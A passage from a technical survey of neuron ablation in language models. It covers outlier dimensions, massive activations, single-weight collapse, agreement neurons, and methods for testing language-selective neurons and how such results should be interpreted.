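The same arithmetic limits what can cause a large rise in perplexity. For perplexity to double, the average loss must rise by 0.69 nats. If only 1 percent of tokens were responsible, the loss on each would have to rise by 69 nats, which would divide the probability of the correct word by about 10^30. When perplexity doubles, the damage has therefore almost certainly spread well beyond the words that depend on one rare property.

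For BLEU, suppose a test set has twenty sentences of 20 words each, and every translation matches its reference exactly. The score is 100. One word in the middle of one sentence then becomes wrong. It breaks one single word, two sequences of two words, three of three and four of four:

| Sequence length | Sequences in the test set | Still matching | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 399 | 0.9975 |
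| 2 | 380 | 378 | 0.9947 |
| 3 | 360 | 357 | 0.9917 |
| 4 | 340 | 336 | 0.9882 |

The geometric mean of the precisions is 0.993, so BLEU falls by 0.7 points, whether the error is in agreement or in meaning. If each of the twenty sentences has one such error, BLEU falls by 14.2 points, close to the loss from removing the top 50 neurons. Real translations start well below 100, so an additional error lowers BLEU by a different amount. A loss of 15 points could come from one wrong verb ending in every sentence or from a few sentences becoming nonsense.

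### Dimensions that disrupt the whole model

Removing just one or two neurons from a transformer can raise its loss dramatically. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found such neurons in the layer outputs of BERT and related models. Each BERT layer ends with layer normalization, which shifts and rescales a word's vector to a standard mean and variance, then multiplies each neuron by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. They looked for neurons whose scaling factor and bias are both at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half of the layers, and loosened these criteria for some models. In the base version of BERT, only neurons 308 and 381 qualify.

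They then set the scaling factor and the bias of these outlier dimensions to zero in every layer, which holds the corresponding neurons at zero throughout the model. The table shows the average loss when the models fill in hidden words in Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Most damaging outlier removed | All outliers removed | Same number of random dimensions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 3.33 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
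| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 3.21 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 5.23 | 7.85 | 2.00 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 | 2.28 |

Removing two dimensions from RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, lowers the typical probability of the correct word from about 14 percent to 0.04 percent. The errors do not point to any one linguistic property. In a passage about the film *Ghostbusters*, the damaged model replaced "action" with "dinner" in a list of the film's qualities, predicted a comma instead of "acclaim", and got words wrong that were visible in its input.

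Kovaleva and colleagues also removed the outliers from versions of BERT that they had fine-tuned on particular tasks. Removing dimension 381 lowered the score by 22.2 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and by 4.4 on judging how similar two sentences are (STS-B). Dimension 308 had the opposite pattern, with losses of 2.2 points on CoLA and 23.4 on STS-B. Removing both dimensions after fine-tuning lowered the scores by 32.3 and 44.1 points, but when both were removed before fine-tuning, the losses were only 2.9 and 1.6. The other dimensions must therefore contain, or be able to acquire, nearly everything these tasks require. The fine-tuned model's reliance on dimension 381 for CoLA is thus not enough to show that this dimension encodes grammaticality.

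### Very large constants

The reason zeroing does so much damage is clearer for a related group of values, called massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median of their hidden state. They occur at only a few tokens, whereas outlier dimensions are large for most words. Meta's LLaMA2-7B has at most four, in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the layer output, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

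Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero once, in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, meaning the number was too large for the computer to represent. In LLaMA2-13B, it rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. Perplexity also stayed at 5.47 and 4.88 when they set the massive activations to their averages over 100 other texts.

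The last result shows that the massive activations hardly depend on the text. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. The model's performance depends on this activation, but a constant value is enough. A value that stays nearly the same whether a sentence is about one committee or several cannot encode whether the noun is plural.

The reason lies in attention. Each attention head gives a word a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, with weights that add up to 1. Massive activations draw most of this weight to their own tokens, which add nearly the same vector to every word. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) interprets this as a workaround that lets the model switch off heads when they aren't needed. Zeroing the massive activations presumably moves this weight to other words, so later layers receive input unlike anything in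 training. The same paper found that changing the normalization can eliminate the massive activations without removing the attention pattern, so the huge values are largely a product of the architecture.

Massive activations can also distort rankings. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) points out that they can make one token's vector dominate all of a layer's hidden states. A method such as SVCCA, which first keeps the dimensions with the most variance, might then describe little besides that token.

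The damage varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations at zero | Massive activations at their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
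| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 | 6.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, like Gemma-3-12B, lost almost no performance when Owen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero. They found no clear way to predict which models would collapse. Perplexity also depends on the test conditions. LLaMA-2-7B reached 8,977 when Owen and colleagues put a beginning-of-text marker before each input, but infinity in the test by Sun and colleagues, who by default did not use the marker. The difference between these values means little, because the model had collapsed in both cases.

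### Single weights and sudden collapse

Removing a single weight can have the same effect. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deleting one parameter can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to chance. Such weights are in the matrix that projects an MLP block's hidden activations back down to the size of the layer output, and Yu and colleagues traced the extreme activations to them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed a collapse in five models after zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone, and removing them had no measurable effect.

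In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent. The model answers correctly when it gives the correct option a lower perplexity than the other three, and it still did this for most questions. Even a perplexity in the tens of thousands therefore does not show that the information in a model is gone.

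Ablation curves for large models often stay flat and then jump. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that removing critical neurons one at a time has almost no effect in six models, while removing the whole set, roughly 10 to 15 neurons or fewer, raises perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Testing single neurons would miss the jump, and ending the curve just before it would make the neurons look unimportant.

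The number of neurons that must be removed before a model collapses also depends on how researchers choose them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that describe images. Removing five neurons inside the MLP blocks of LLaVA-1.5 raised perplexity by a factor of 2,200 to 4,900, and the model produced only end-of-sentence tokens. Collapsing InstructBLIP required removing 1,200 to 10,600 neurons, depending on the object in the picture, and perplexity then rose by a factor of only 31 to 152. But Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by the size of their activations and InstructBLIP's by activation and gradient together. Part of the difference may come from the rankings, so the counts do not show that language is more localized in LLaVA.

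### Outliers with an identifiable function

Dimensions with large activations do not always act as constants. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They called a dimension an outlier if its activation is among the most extreme 1 percent for at least half of the inputs. Each model has between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand. Zeroing them lowered next-word prediction accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent in Pythia-12B and from 49.9 to 32.2 percent in Qwen-14B, but only from 42.7 to 42.5 percent in OPT-13B. Removing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

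Macocco and colleagues looked at which words the models predicted and found that, in most of the models, the outlier dimensions favor frequent words. Pythia predicted 7,504 different tokens when intact and 11,116 without the outliers. With only the outliers, it predicted 195, most often "the" and "a". Since these are among the most frequent English words, a researcher who measured only the effect on determiners might have called the outliers determiner neurons.

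Outlier dimensions can confound tests of linguistic rankings. Probeless can rank a dimension with very large values high for many properties even if that dimension separates none of them well. If dimension 308 of BERT-base is among the top 50 neurons for tense, removing those 50 may raise the loss sharply for reasons unrelated to tense. A random control would usually not reveal the problem, because 50 random neurons out of 768 include at least one of the two outliers only about 13 percent of the time. A better control would use neurons with activations of similar size, or exclude the outliers from both sets.

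### Inferring location from a change in the score

A large drop shows that the model does not work properly when those neurons are zero and its other weights are unchanged. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that such a drop may reflect the neurons' importance or just the unfamiliar values, since real activations are seldom zero. They add that an ablation can at most show that neurons are necessary for a task, not that they are sufficient or that no other neurons are involved. To connect a large drop to tense, a researcher would need to show that the errors fall mainly on tense and that the model needs the neurons' activations to vary with tense.

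A small rise in average loss can hide a large rise on the tokens a property affects, if those tokens are rare. If the property affects a share f of the tokens and the average loss rises by d, the loss on those tokens can have risen by as much as d/f, provided that no other tokens improved. With d = 0.007 nats and f = 1 percent, that is 0.7 nats, enough for the model to have completely lost the ability to distinguish "is" from "are". If the property affects every token, the rise is only 0.007 nats, so the model can predict almost as well without the zeroed neurons. It may still use them when they are present, if other neurons can take over.

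If zeroing the top neurons in a ranking harms BLEU or perplexity more than zeroing the bottom ones, the ranking is related to how much the model's performance depends on each neuron. When the ranking comes from a part-of-speech probe, this relation may reflect parts of speech, but it may also reflect word position, word frequency or the size of the activations. Dalvi and colleagues' results are evidence that translation in the English-French model depends more on the top cross-model neurons than on the top part-of-speech neurons, but they do not show where the model encodes parts of speech.

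## Zeroing neurons and testing a specific grammatical behaviour

BLEU and perplexity average over every word of a text, so neither shows which ability an ablation has removed. Researchers can find out by testing one behavior that depends on the linguistic property and another that does not. Suppose researchers set 50 neurons to zero, and the model then prefers "the keys is" as often as "the keys are", but still continues "France, whose capital," with "Paris" as reliably as before. The 50 neurons then matter for grammatical number in particular. If the model fails at both tests, it may have stopped working altogether.

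### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys on the cabinet are here" and "The keys on the cabinet is here", with only one of them grammatical. The simplest test gives the model the words before the verb and checks whether

p(are | The keys on the cabinet) > p(is | The keys on the cabinet).

Other tests compare the probabilities of the complete sentences. BLiMP, the collection that Wang and colleagues used to test their probes, has 67,000 pairs in 67 grammatical categories. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, score each sentence of N tokens by its average log-probability per token,

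(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and count the model as correct if the grammatical sentence scores higher. A model that guesses is right half the time.

This measure can change sharply when perplexity barely does. In the earlier example, perplexity rose only from 20.1 to 20.2 when the model could no longer choose between "is" and "are", but its accuracy on minimal pairs for those verbs would fall from nearly 100 percent to 50 percent.

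Accuracy changes only when ablation changes which verb form is more likely. If ablation lowers the probability of the correct verb "are" from 0.80 to 0.30 and raises that of "is" from 0.05 to 0.25, the model still counts as correct, although the two forms are now almost equally likely. For agreement, Hanna and colleagues therefore measure the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect verbs, which falls from 0.75 to 0.05 in this example.

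### Two number units in a recurrent model

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic experiment of this kind. The model was an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two hidden layers of 650 neurons each. The researchers set each of the 1,300 hidden-state neurons to zero, one at a time, and each time tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. The test sentences followed fixed patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

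Only two neurons, both in the second layer, had an exceptional effect. The table gives accuracies in percent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

| Example | Subject | Intact model | Neuron 776 at zero | Neuron 988 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | singular | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | plural | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | singular | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
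| the boys openly and deliberately greet | plural | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | plural | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the car greets | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | singular | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | plural | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | singular | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
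| the boys near the car kindly greet | plural | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |

Zeroing neuron 776 harms agreement only with plural subjects, and zeroing neuron 988 harms it only with singular ones. Each neuron therefore serves as a control for the other, since a general breakdown would have harmed agreement with both kinds of subject, and in the short sentences too. Agreement suffers most when a noun of the opposite grammatical number stands between the subject and the verb.

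The results also depend on the test sentences. On a mixed set of agreement sentences collected from real text, zeroing neuron 776, the plural neuron, lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but zeroing neuron 988, the singular neuron, had no comparable effect. A researcher who used only this set would have missed the singular neuron.

Lakretz and colleagues then examined how the two neurons retain the number of the subject. Each LSTM neuron has a memory cell C, which the network updates at every word:

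Cₜ = fₜ · Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · C̃ₜ

The forget gate f sets how much of the old value remains, and the input gate i sets how much of the new value C̃ enters. Both lie between 0 and 1. To store a plural subject, a neuron needs f near 0 and i near 1 at "boys", so that the new value replaces the old one. It then needs f near 1 and i near 0 during "near the car", so that "car" cannot overwrite the stored value. The measured gates of both neurons largely follow this pattern. Each neuron's outgoing weights to singular and plural verb forms also have opposite signs, so the stored value directly raises the probability of one form and lowers that of the other.

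The gates may also explain why the damage is one-sided. Neuron 776 takes in new content mainly when the subject is plural. With a singular subject, its cell presumably stays close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little.

Other neurons also encode number. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activity of all neurons except these two at the subject, then applied it to later words in sentences like "the boys near the car greet". It predicted the subject's number well up to the second "the". At "car" its AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell to about zero. A score of zero means that the classifier got the answer reversed, so these neurons had switched to the number of the latest noun. The latest noun's number is enough to choose the verb form in "the boys greet" but is misleading in "the boys near the car greet". Number is therefore localized when the model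 must remember it past another noun, and more distributed when it only needs the latest noun's number. A probe tested only at the subject would not have revealed this difference.

Zeroing one neuron at a time would miss any information that two neurons carry redundantly, so the experiment cannot rule out other number neurons. Lakretz and colleagues replicated their key findings with differently initialized versions of the model. They also found that neuron 1150 tracks whether a phrase separates the subject from its verb and has strong connections to the two number neurons. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes the neuron's activity as following the main subject-verb dependency across various sentence constructions.

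### Few neurons or many in transformers

Results for transformers depend heavily on how researchers define the neurons and the cut-off. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that agreement neurons were sparser in masked models, which fill in hidden words as BERT does, than in models that predict the next word. For simple agreement, one set of neurons strongly favored the grammatical verb, but many more weakly favored the wrong one, so the model's overall preference for the correct form was weak. Zeroing the second group might improve agreement, so the change in accuracy from zeroing a mixed set can understate how much the individual neurons matter.

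Many researchers came to doubt that individual neurons were the right units for such work and turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against this step in *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*. Shilov and colleagues report that Arora, Wu and colleagues found circuits for subject-verb agreement made of ordinary MLP neurons that were about as small and as faithful as circuits made of autoencoder features. A circuit here is a part of the model that preserves a behavior when the rest is disabled, and its faithfulness is how well it preserves that behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues scored neurons with relevance patching, a method from *RelP* (2025), which tested it on agreement in the small model Pythia-70M.

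*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an even smaller group of neurons. In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement. The same circuit works for other forms of subject-verb agreement and for sentences from Wikipedia. The model learned agreement within the first 2 percent of training steps and performed well from then on, but the circuit kept changing. It became sparser, and some neurons began contributing to a different attention head. Agreement can therefore become more localized during training while the behavior stays the same, so two models with equal accuracy may differ in how sparsely they encode number.

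Hanna and colleagues count neurons differently from Arora and colleagues, which may explain why their results look so different. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuits that retain at least 85 percent of a model's performance on a task. Their circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks contained around a quarter of the model on average, and their neuron circuits were closer to this size than to the size of circuits made of single connections. They define a neuron as one dimension of the vector that an attention head or MLP block adds to the model, whereas Arora and colleagues count neurons inside the MLP blocks. One neuron inside an MLP block can change every dimension of the block's output, so a few of the neurons that Arora and colleagues count can correspond to many of those that Hanna and colleagues count.

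### Changing the part of speech of the next word

A model's next-word predictions can also show whether it depends on a property. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, tested this for parts of speech in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, each with 14,336 MLP neurons. They took unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus and kept only those where the real next word and ten continuations by another language model all had the same part of speech.

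For each sentence, the researchers scored the MLP neurons with integrated gradients, which raises a neuron from zero to its actual value in small steps and adds up the effect on the output. They kept the top 5 percent of neurons in each layer. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in these lists. The four sets overlapped considerably, with an average of 207 different neurons per layer out of a possible 400. A chi-squared test then removed neurons whose appearances did not depend significantly on the part of speech, which left 5,228 of 458,752 neurons, or 1.1 percent.

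When the researchers disabled these neurons, the part of speech of the most likely next word changed in 41.2 percent of cases on average. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6 percent of cases.

| Original part of speech | Changed, selected neurons disabled | Changed, random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
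| Adverb | 37.0% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

This measure tests the property more directly than perplexity does, and the choice of sentences makes most changes likely to be errors. But it leaves out how often the predicted word changed. If the model gave a different word in nearly every case, most of the replacements still had the right part of speech, and the damage would hardly be specific to grammar. The measure also leaves out which part of speech replaced the original. A model that always predicted a noun would score 0 percent for nouns and 100 percent for the other three, an average of 75, whatever the disabled neurons encode. The low figure for nouns would be consistent with a weaker bias toward nouns.

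The random control is also weak because Saki Norouzi and colleagues first chose neurons for their strong effect on the predicted word, and any neurons with an equally strong effect would probably change the output more than random ones. A fairer comparison would use the roughly 1,400 neurons that passed every step except the chi-squared test. The ablation also cannot show that some neurons serve verbs and others nouns, because it removed the neurons for all four parts of speech together. Removing each group separately and measuring all four rates would test that.

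### Grammar units and BLiMP

Some researchers find neurons for grammar by a method from brain imaging, where a "localizer" compares activity under two conditions and selects the regions that respond differently. In language models, they compare each neuron's activations on two sets of texts, usually by Welch's t-test:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the neuron's average activations in the two sets, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of texts. A neuron ranks high if the difference between its averages is large relative to its variation.

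*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), by Kryvosheieva and colleagues, applies this approach to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. The neurons it selects in the layer outputs support the models' performance on grammar, and different types of agreement share many of them. These types include agreement between a subject and its verb, as in "the keys are", and between a determiner and its noun, as in "these keys". A model could have learned these as separate rules, so shared neurons are evidence that it treats agreement partly as a single category. The overlap alone does not show what the shared neurons contribute. They might encode grammatical number, which both kinds of agreement require, or a more general signal that two words match.

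Issam and colleagues used the method on small models with the GPT-2 design, each trained on English and one of 15 other languages. For each BLiMP category, they compared activations on the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 5 percent of neurons with the highest t values in each part of the model. They examined activations inside the MLP blocks and the vectors that the attention blocks compute. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on BLiMP by about 3 percent, while zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it by less than 1 percent.

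A fall of 3 percent is small for a targeted removal. The intact models score above 70 percent and chance is 50, so most of their ability to recognize grammatical sentences remains. The selected neurons contribute more than average, but either other neurons support the same judgments or the selection missed important ones. Both selection and scoring relied on BLiMP, so the result does not show how the neurons affect agreement in ordinary text.

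When Issam and colleagues instead chose neurons in the layer outputs, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues had done, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy about as much as zeroing random ones. The researchers conclude that removing layer-output neurons degrades the model in general rather than isolating its knowledge of grammar. But when they put a translation into the other language before each English sentence, zeroing the selected layer-output neurons lowered accuracy by nearly 5 percent, more than zeroing the attention and MLP neurons did. Whether a set of neurons appears specific to grammar can therefore depend on the context.

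Zeroing random neurons for comparison shows whether the choice of neurons matters, but not whether the damage is confined to grammar. Establishing the second point would require testing the same ablated model on a non-grammatical task, such as naming capitals, and finding little or no drop in its score.

### Whether language models have a language network

Certain regions of the human brain respond more to well-formed sentences than to lists of non-words, and hardly respond to mathematics or music. Neuroscientists call these regions the language network, although some dispute the evidence for it. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a counterpart in language models. They selected the neurons whose activations differed most significantly between sentences and lists of non-words, and set them to zero. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying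 Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), this significantly impaired performance on linguistic tasks. The selected neurons also predicted recordings of human brain activity better than randomly chosen neurons did. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that the selected neurons form a language network.

Hanna and colleagues reject this inference for two reasons. First, as they warn more generally, the damage may come from the unfamiliar zeros. Second, a method that looks for large differences in activation is prone to select outlier dimensions, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Zeroing these would damage language along with everything else the model does. Hanna and colleagues raise a related objection to a study by Zhang and colleagues, who zeroed parameters and identified a "core linguistic region" without checking that the damage was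 confined to language.

If the selection uses the t-test, as Issam and colleagues say it does, an outlier neuron won't be selected for its size alone, which weakens the second objection. Suppose a neuron averages 1.0 on sentences and 0.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an outlier's values are exactly 20 times larger. The difference between the outlier's averages is 4 instead of 0.2, but its standard deviation is also 20 times larger, so t is the same for both neurons.

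An outlier dimension could still be selected for another reason. Macocco and colleagues found that the outlier dimensions of many models favor frequent words, which lists of non-words don't contain. Such a dimension would respond differently to the two sets of texts without being specific to language in the intended sense. Researchers could test for this by counting the known outliers among the selected neurons and repeating the ablation without them.

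Hanna and colleagues used circuits to study the underlying question. They chose five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement and the plural of invented words, and five that depend on reasoning or knowledge, such as finding a country's capital. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they located the circuit for each task and disabled the rest of the model by replacing its activations with those from a different input rather than with zeros. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

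If models had a single language network, circuits for the formal tasks should overlap strongly with each other and hardly at all with circuits for other tasks. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a non-formal one, so agreement and the other formal tasks have largely separate circuits.

A second measure gave a different picture. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and calculated how much of the full model's performance it preserved:

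F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the performance of the intact model, m_C that of the circuit alone, and m_∅ that of the model on the altered input. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it contributes nothing. The median F was 0.11 for two different formal tasks. Between the two groups, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Grouping the tasks by these values put the formal tasks in their own cluster, most clearly with circuits made of neurons.

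Hanna and colleagues therefore find some evidence for a division, but not for a single set of neurons that handles all of language. An F of 0.11 is also low, since it means that a typical formal circuit loses almost nine-tenths of the performance on another formal task. This is compatible with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' result, because two kinds of agreement have much more in common with each other than agreement has with, say, knowing that a rose is a flower. The disagreement has continued, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites both papers, takes the view, as its title indicates, that models do develop separate modules.

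### Testing whether a few neurons are enough

An ablation that lowers performance does not show that the removed neurons are sufficient for the behavior. Shilov and colleagues tested both necessity and sufficiency for thousands of groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, without choosing the behaviors in advance.

They ran ten million prompts through the model and recorded, for each prompt, the five neurons in each layer with the highest gradient times activation. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a network clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into communities and kept those with up to 128 members. They excluded 17 "always on" neurons, which ranked among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts and so could not be specific to any behavior.

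The tests compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after an intervention. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(w) · log( p(w) / q(w) ),

where p(w) is the original probability of token w, q(w) is its probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was completely certain of one token, a divergence of 0.2 means that this token keeps 82 percent of its probability, and a divergence of 0.7 means that it keeps half.

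For a prompt x, a community C and a set of layers S, a community has to pass three tests:

- Necessity: zeroing the members of C in the layers S gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Sufficiency: zeroing all MLP neurons in S except C and the always-on neurons gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- Layer necessity: zeroing all MLP neurons in S except the always-on neurons gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

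The last test prevents a misleading result. If the MLP neurons in S together contribute nothing to a prediction, the model does equally well without them, so any community would pass the sufficiency test. A community could also pass the necessity test if its only role were to cancel the influence of other neurons in the same layers, because zeroing it alone would do damage even though zeroing all the MLP neurons in S would not.

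The researchers' main example is a community of six neurons in six layers, between layers 2 and 14. It raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel after the article "an". They sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", independently of whether the community had passed the tests on them, and found:

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the probability of the top token |
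|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero all except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Zero all except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token had an average probability of 0.57 before the intervention, so a change of 0.42 is large. Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect on most prompts. For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without the six targeted neurons it predicts "crucial". The replacement fits the meaning and breaks only the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. A KL divergence or a rise in perplexity cannot show such a specific error.

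Zeroing the six neurons does more damage than zeroing nearly all 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers. Some of the other neurons may therefore favor words that begin with a consonant, with the six outweighing them in the intact model. The six neurons are "sufficient" to replace the MLP computation of six layers at one word, but not to carry out the whole behavior alone. The model also kept the four always-on neurons, all its attention heads, the MLP blocks of its other 26 layers, and everything it had computed at earlier words, since the researchers intervened only at the last position.

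The community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts in the wider evaluation, and 99.7 percent of these ended in "an", which suggests a highly specific function. But the researchers tried a community only on prompts where at least one member was already among the most important neurons, so the figure does not measure how zeroing the six neurons affects all other text.

Other communities relate to properties that probes have long targeted. Nine neurons in nine layers affect the choice between "is" and "are" after "there". Without them, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is" instead of "are". Another nine, in layers 0 to 6, detect the plural ending "-s". Zeroing them changed the model's prediction after "Finally, some NGOs" from "are" to "leaders", as if the text had read "some NGO". These groups are localized in that they contain few neurons, but they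 span many layers, so a study of any single layer would find only one or two members.

Communities explained 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, meaning that at least one community passed all the tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7 percent when a single community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3 percent when it had to pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained 6.7 percent. Randomly shuffled groups explained about 3 percent, so roughly a third of the 10.3 percent may not depend on having found the right neurons.

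Another language model classified only 2.9 percent of the communities as grammatical, but these accounted for 15.3 percent of the explained prompts. A few small groups thus handle very common grammatical choices. The researchers suggest that models may have dedicated neurons for frequent computations that need a precise answer, but note that their method also finds frequent behaviors more easily.

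The remaining 90 percent of prompts do not show that most behaviors are distributed. Shilov and colleagues point out that the search may miss a small group of neurons because the data contain too few relevant prompts, because the scores fail to identify the neurons, or because the clustering separates them. The search likely misses such a group for agreement between distant words, since some of its neurons may act at the subject, several words before the position where the researchers intervened.

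## Ablating language-selective neurons and comparing languages

Researchers can use perplexity to find out what an ablation has removed if they ablate two sets of neurons in turn and measure the damage on two kinds of text. In studies of multilingual models, they remove neurons that respond mainly to Chinese, measure perplexity on Chinese and English text, and repeat the test with neurons that respond mainly to English. Perplexity is an average over the whole text, so damage to a rare property may barely change it, but damage to Chinese is visible because nearly every word of a Chinese text is Chinese.

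### Reading the two-by-two table

These invented numbers are rises in average loss per token, in nats, for four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Neurons removed | Chinese text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific effect | Chinese-selective | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| | English-selective | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| General damage | Chinese-selective | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | English-selective | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-sided effect | Chinese-selective | 2.0 | 0.1 |
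| | English-selective | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chinese more fragile | Chinese-selective | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| | English-selective | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Let d(a, b) be the rise in loss on language b after removing the neurons selective for language a. The selectivity of each set (unrelated to the selectivity of a probe) and the interaction I are

S_zh = d(zh, zh) − d(zh, en)

S_en = d(en, en) − d(en, zh)

I = S_zh + S_en

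If the effect is specific, both selectivities are 1.9 and I is 3.8, a pattern neuroscientists call a double dissociation. If the damage is general, all three values are zero. If Chinese is simply easier to damage, S_zh is 1.5 and S_en is −1.5, so I is zero. A researcher who removed only the Chinese-selective neurons would see the positive S_zh and mistake this fragility for a specific effect. But a positive interaction does not establish a double dissociation, because I is also positive, at 1.9, when the effect is one-sided.

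The comparison should use loss rather than perplexity. A 0.5-nat increase in loss raises perplexity from 5 to 8.2 in one language and from 20 to 33 in another. The second increase in perplexity is four times as large, although the damage is the same.

### Selecting neurons by how often they are active

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the entropy-based method that most later studies use or criticize. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through models such as LLaMA-2. For each neuron inside the MLP blocks, they recorded the share of tokens p_k in language k on which its activation was above zero. They then rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and computed the entropy:

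q_k = p_k / Σ p_m

LAPE = −Σ q_k · log q_k

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has the maximum entropy, 1.95. One that is active on 60 percent of Chinese tokens and 5 percent of tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.23. Tang and colleagues selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding any that were not active often enough in at least one language.

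Zeroing the neurons for one language mainly raised the perplexity of that language. Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the answers of LLaMA-2-70B to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Neurons at zero | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
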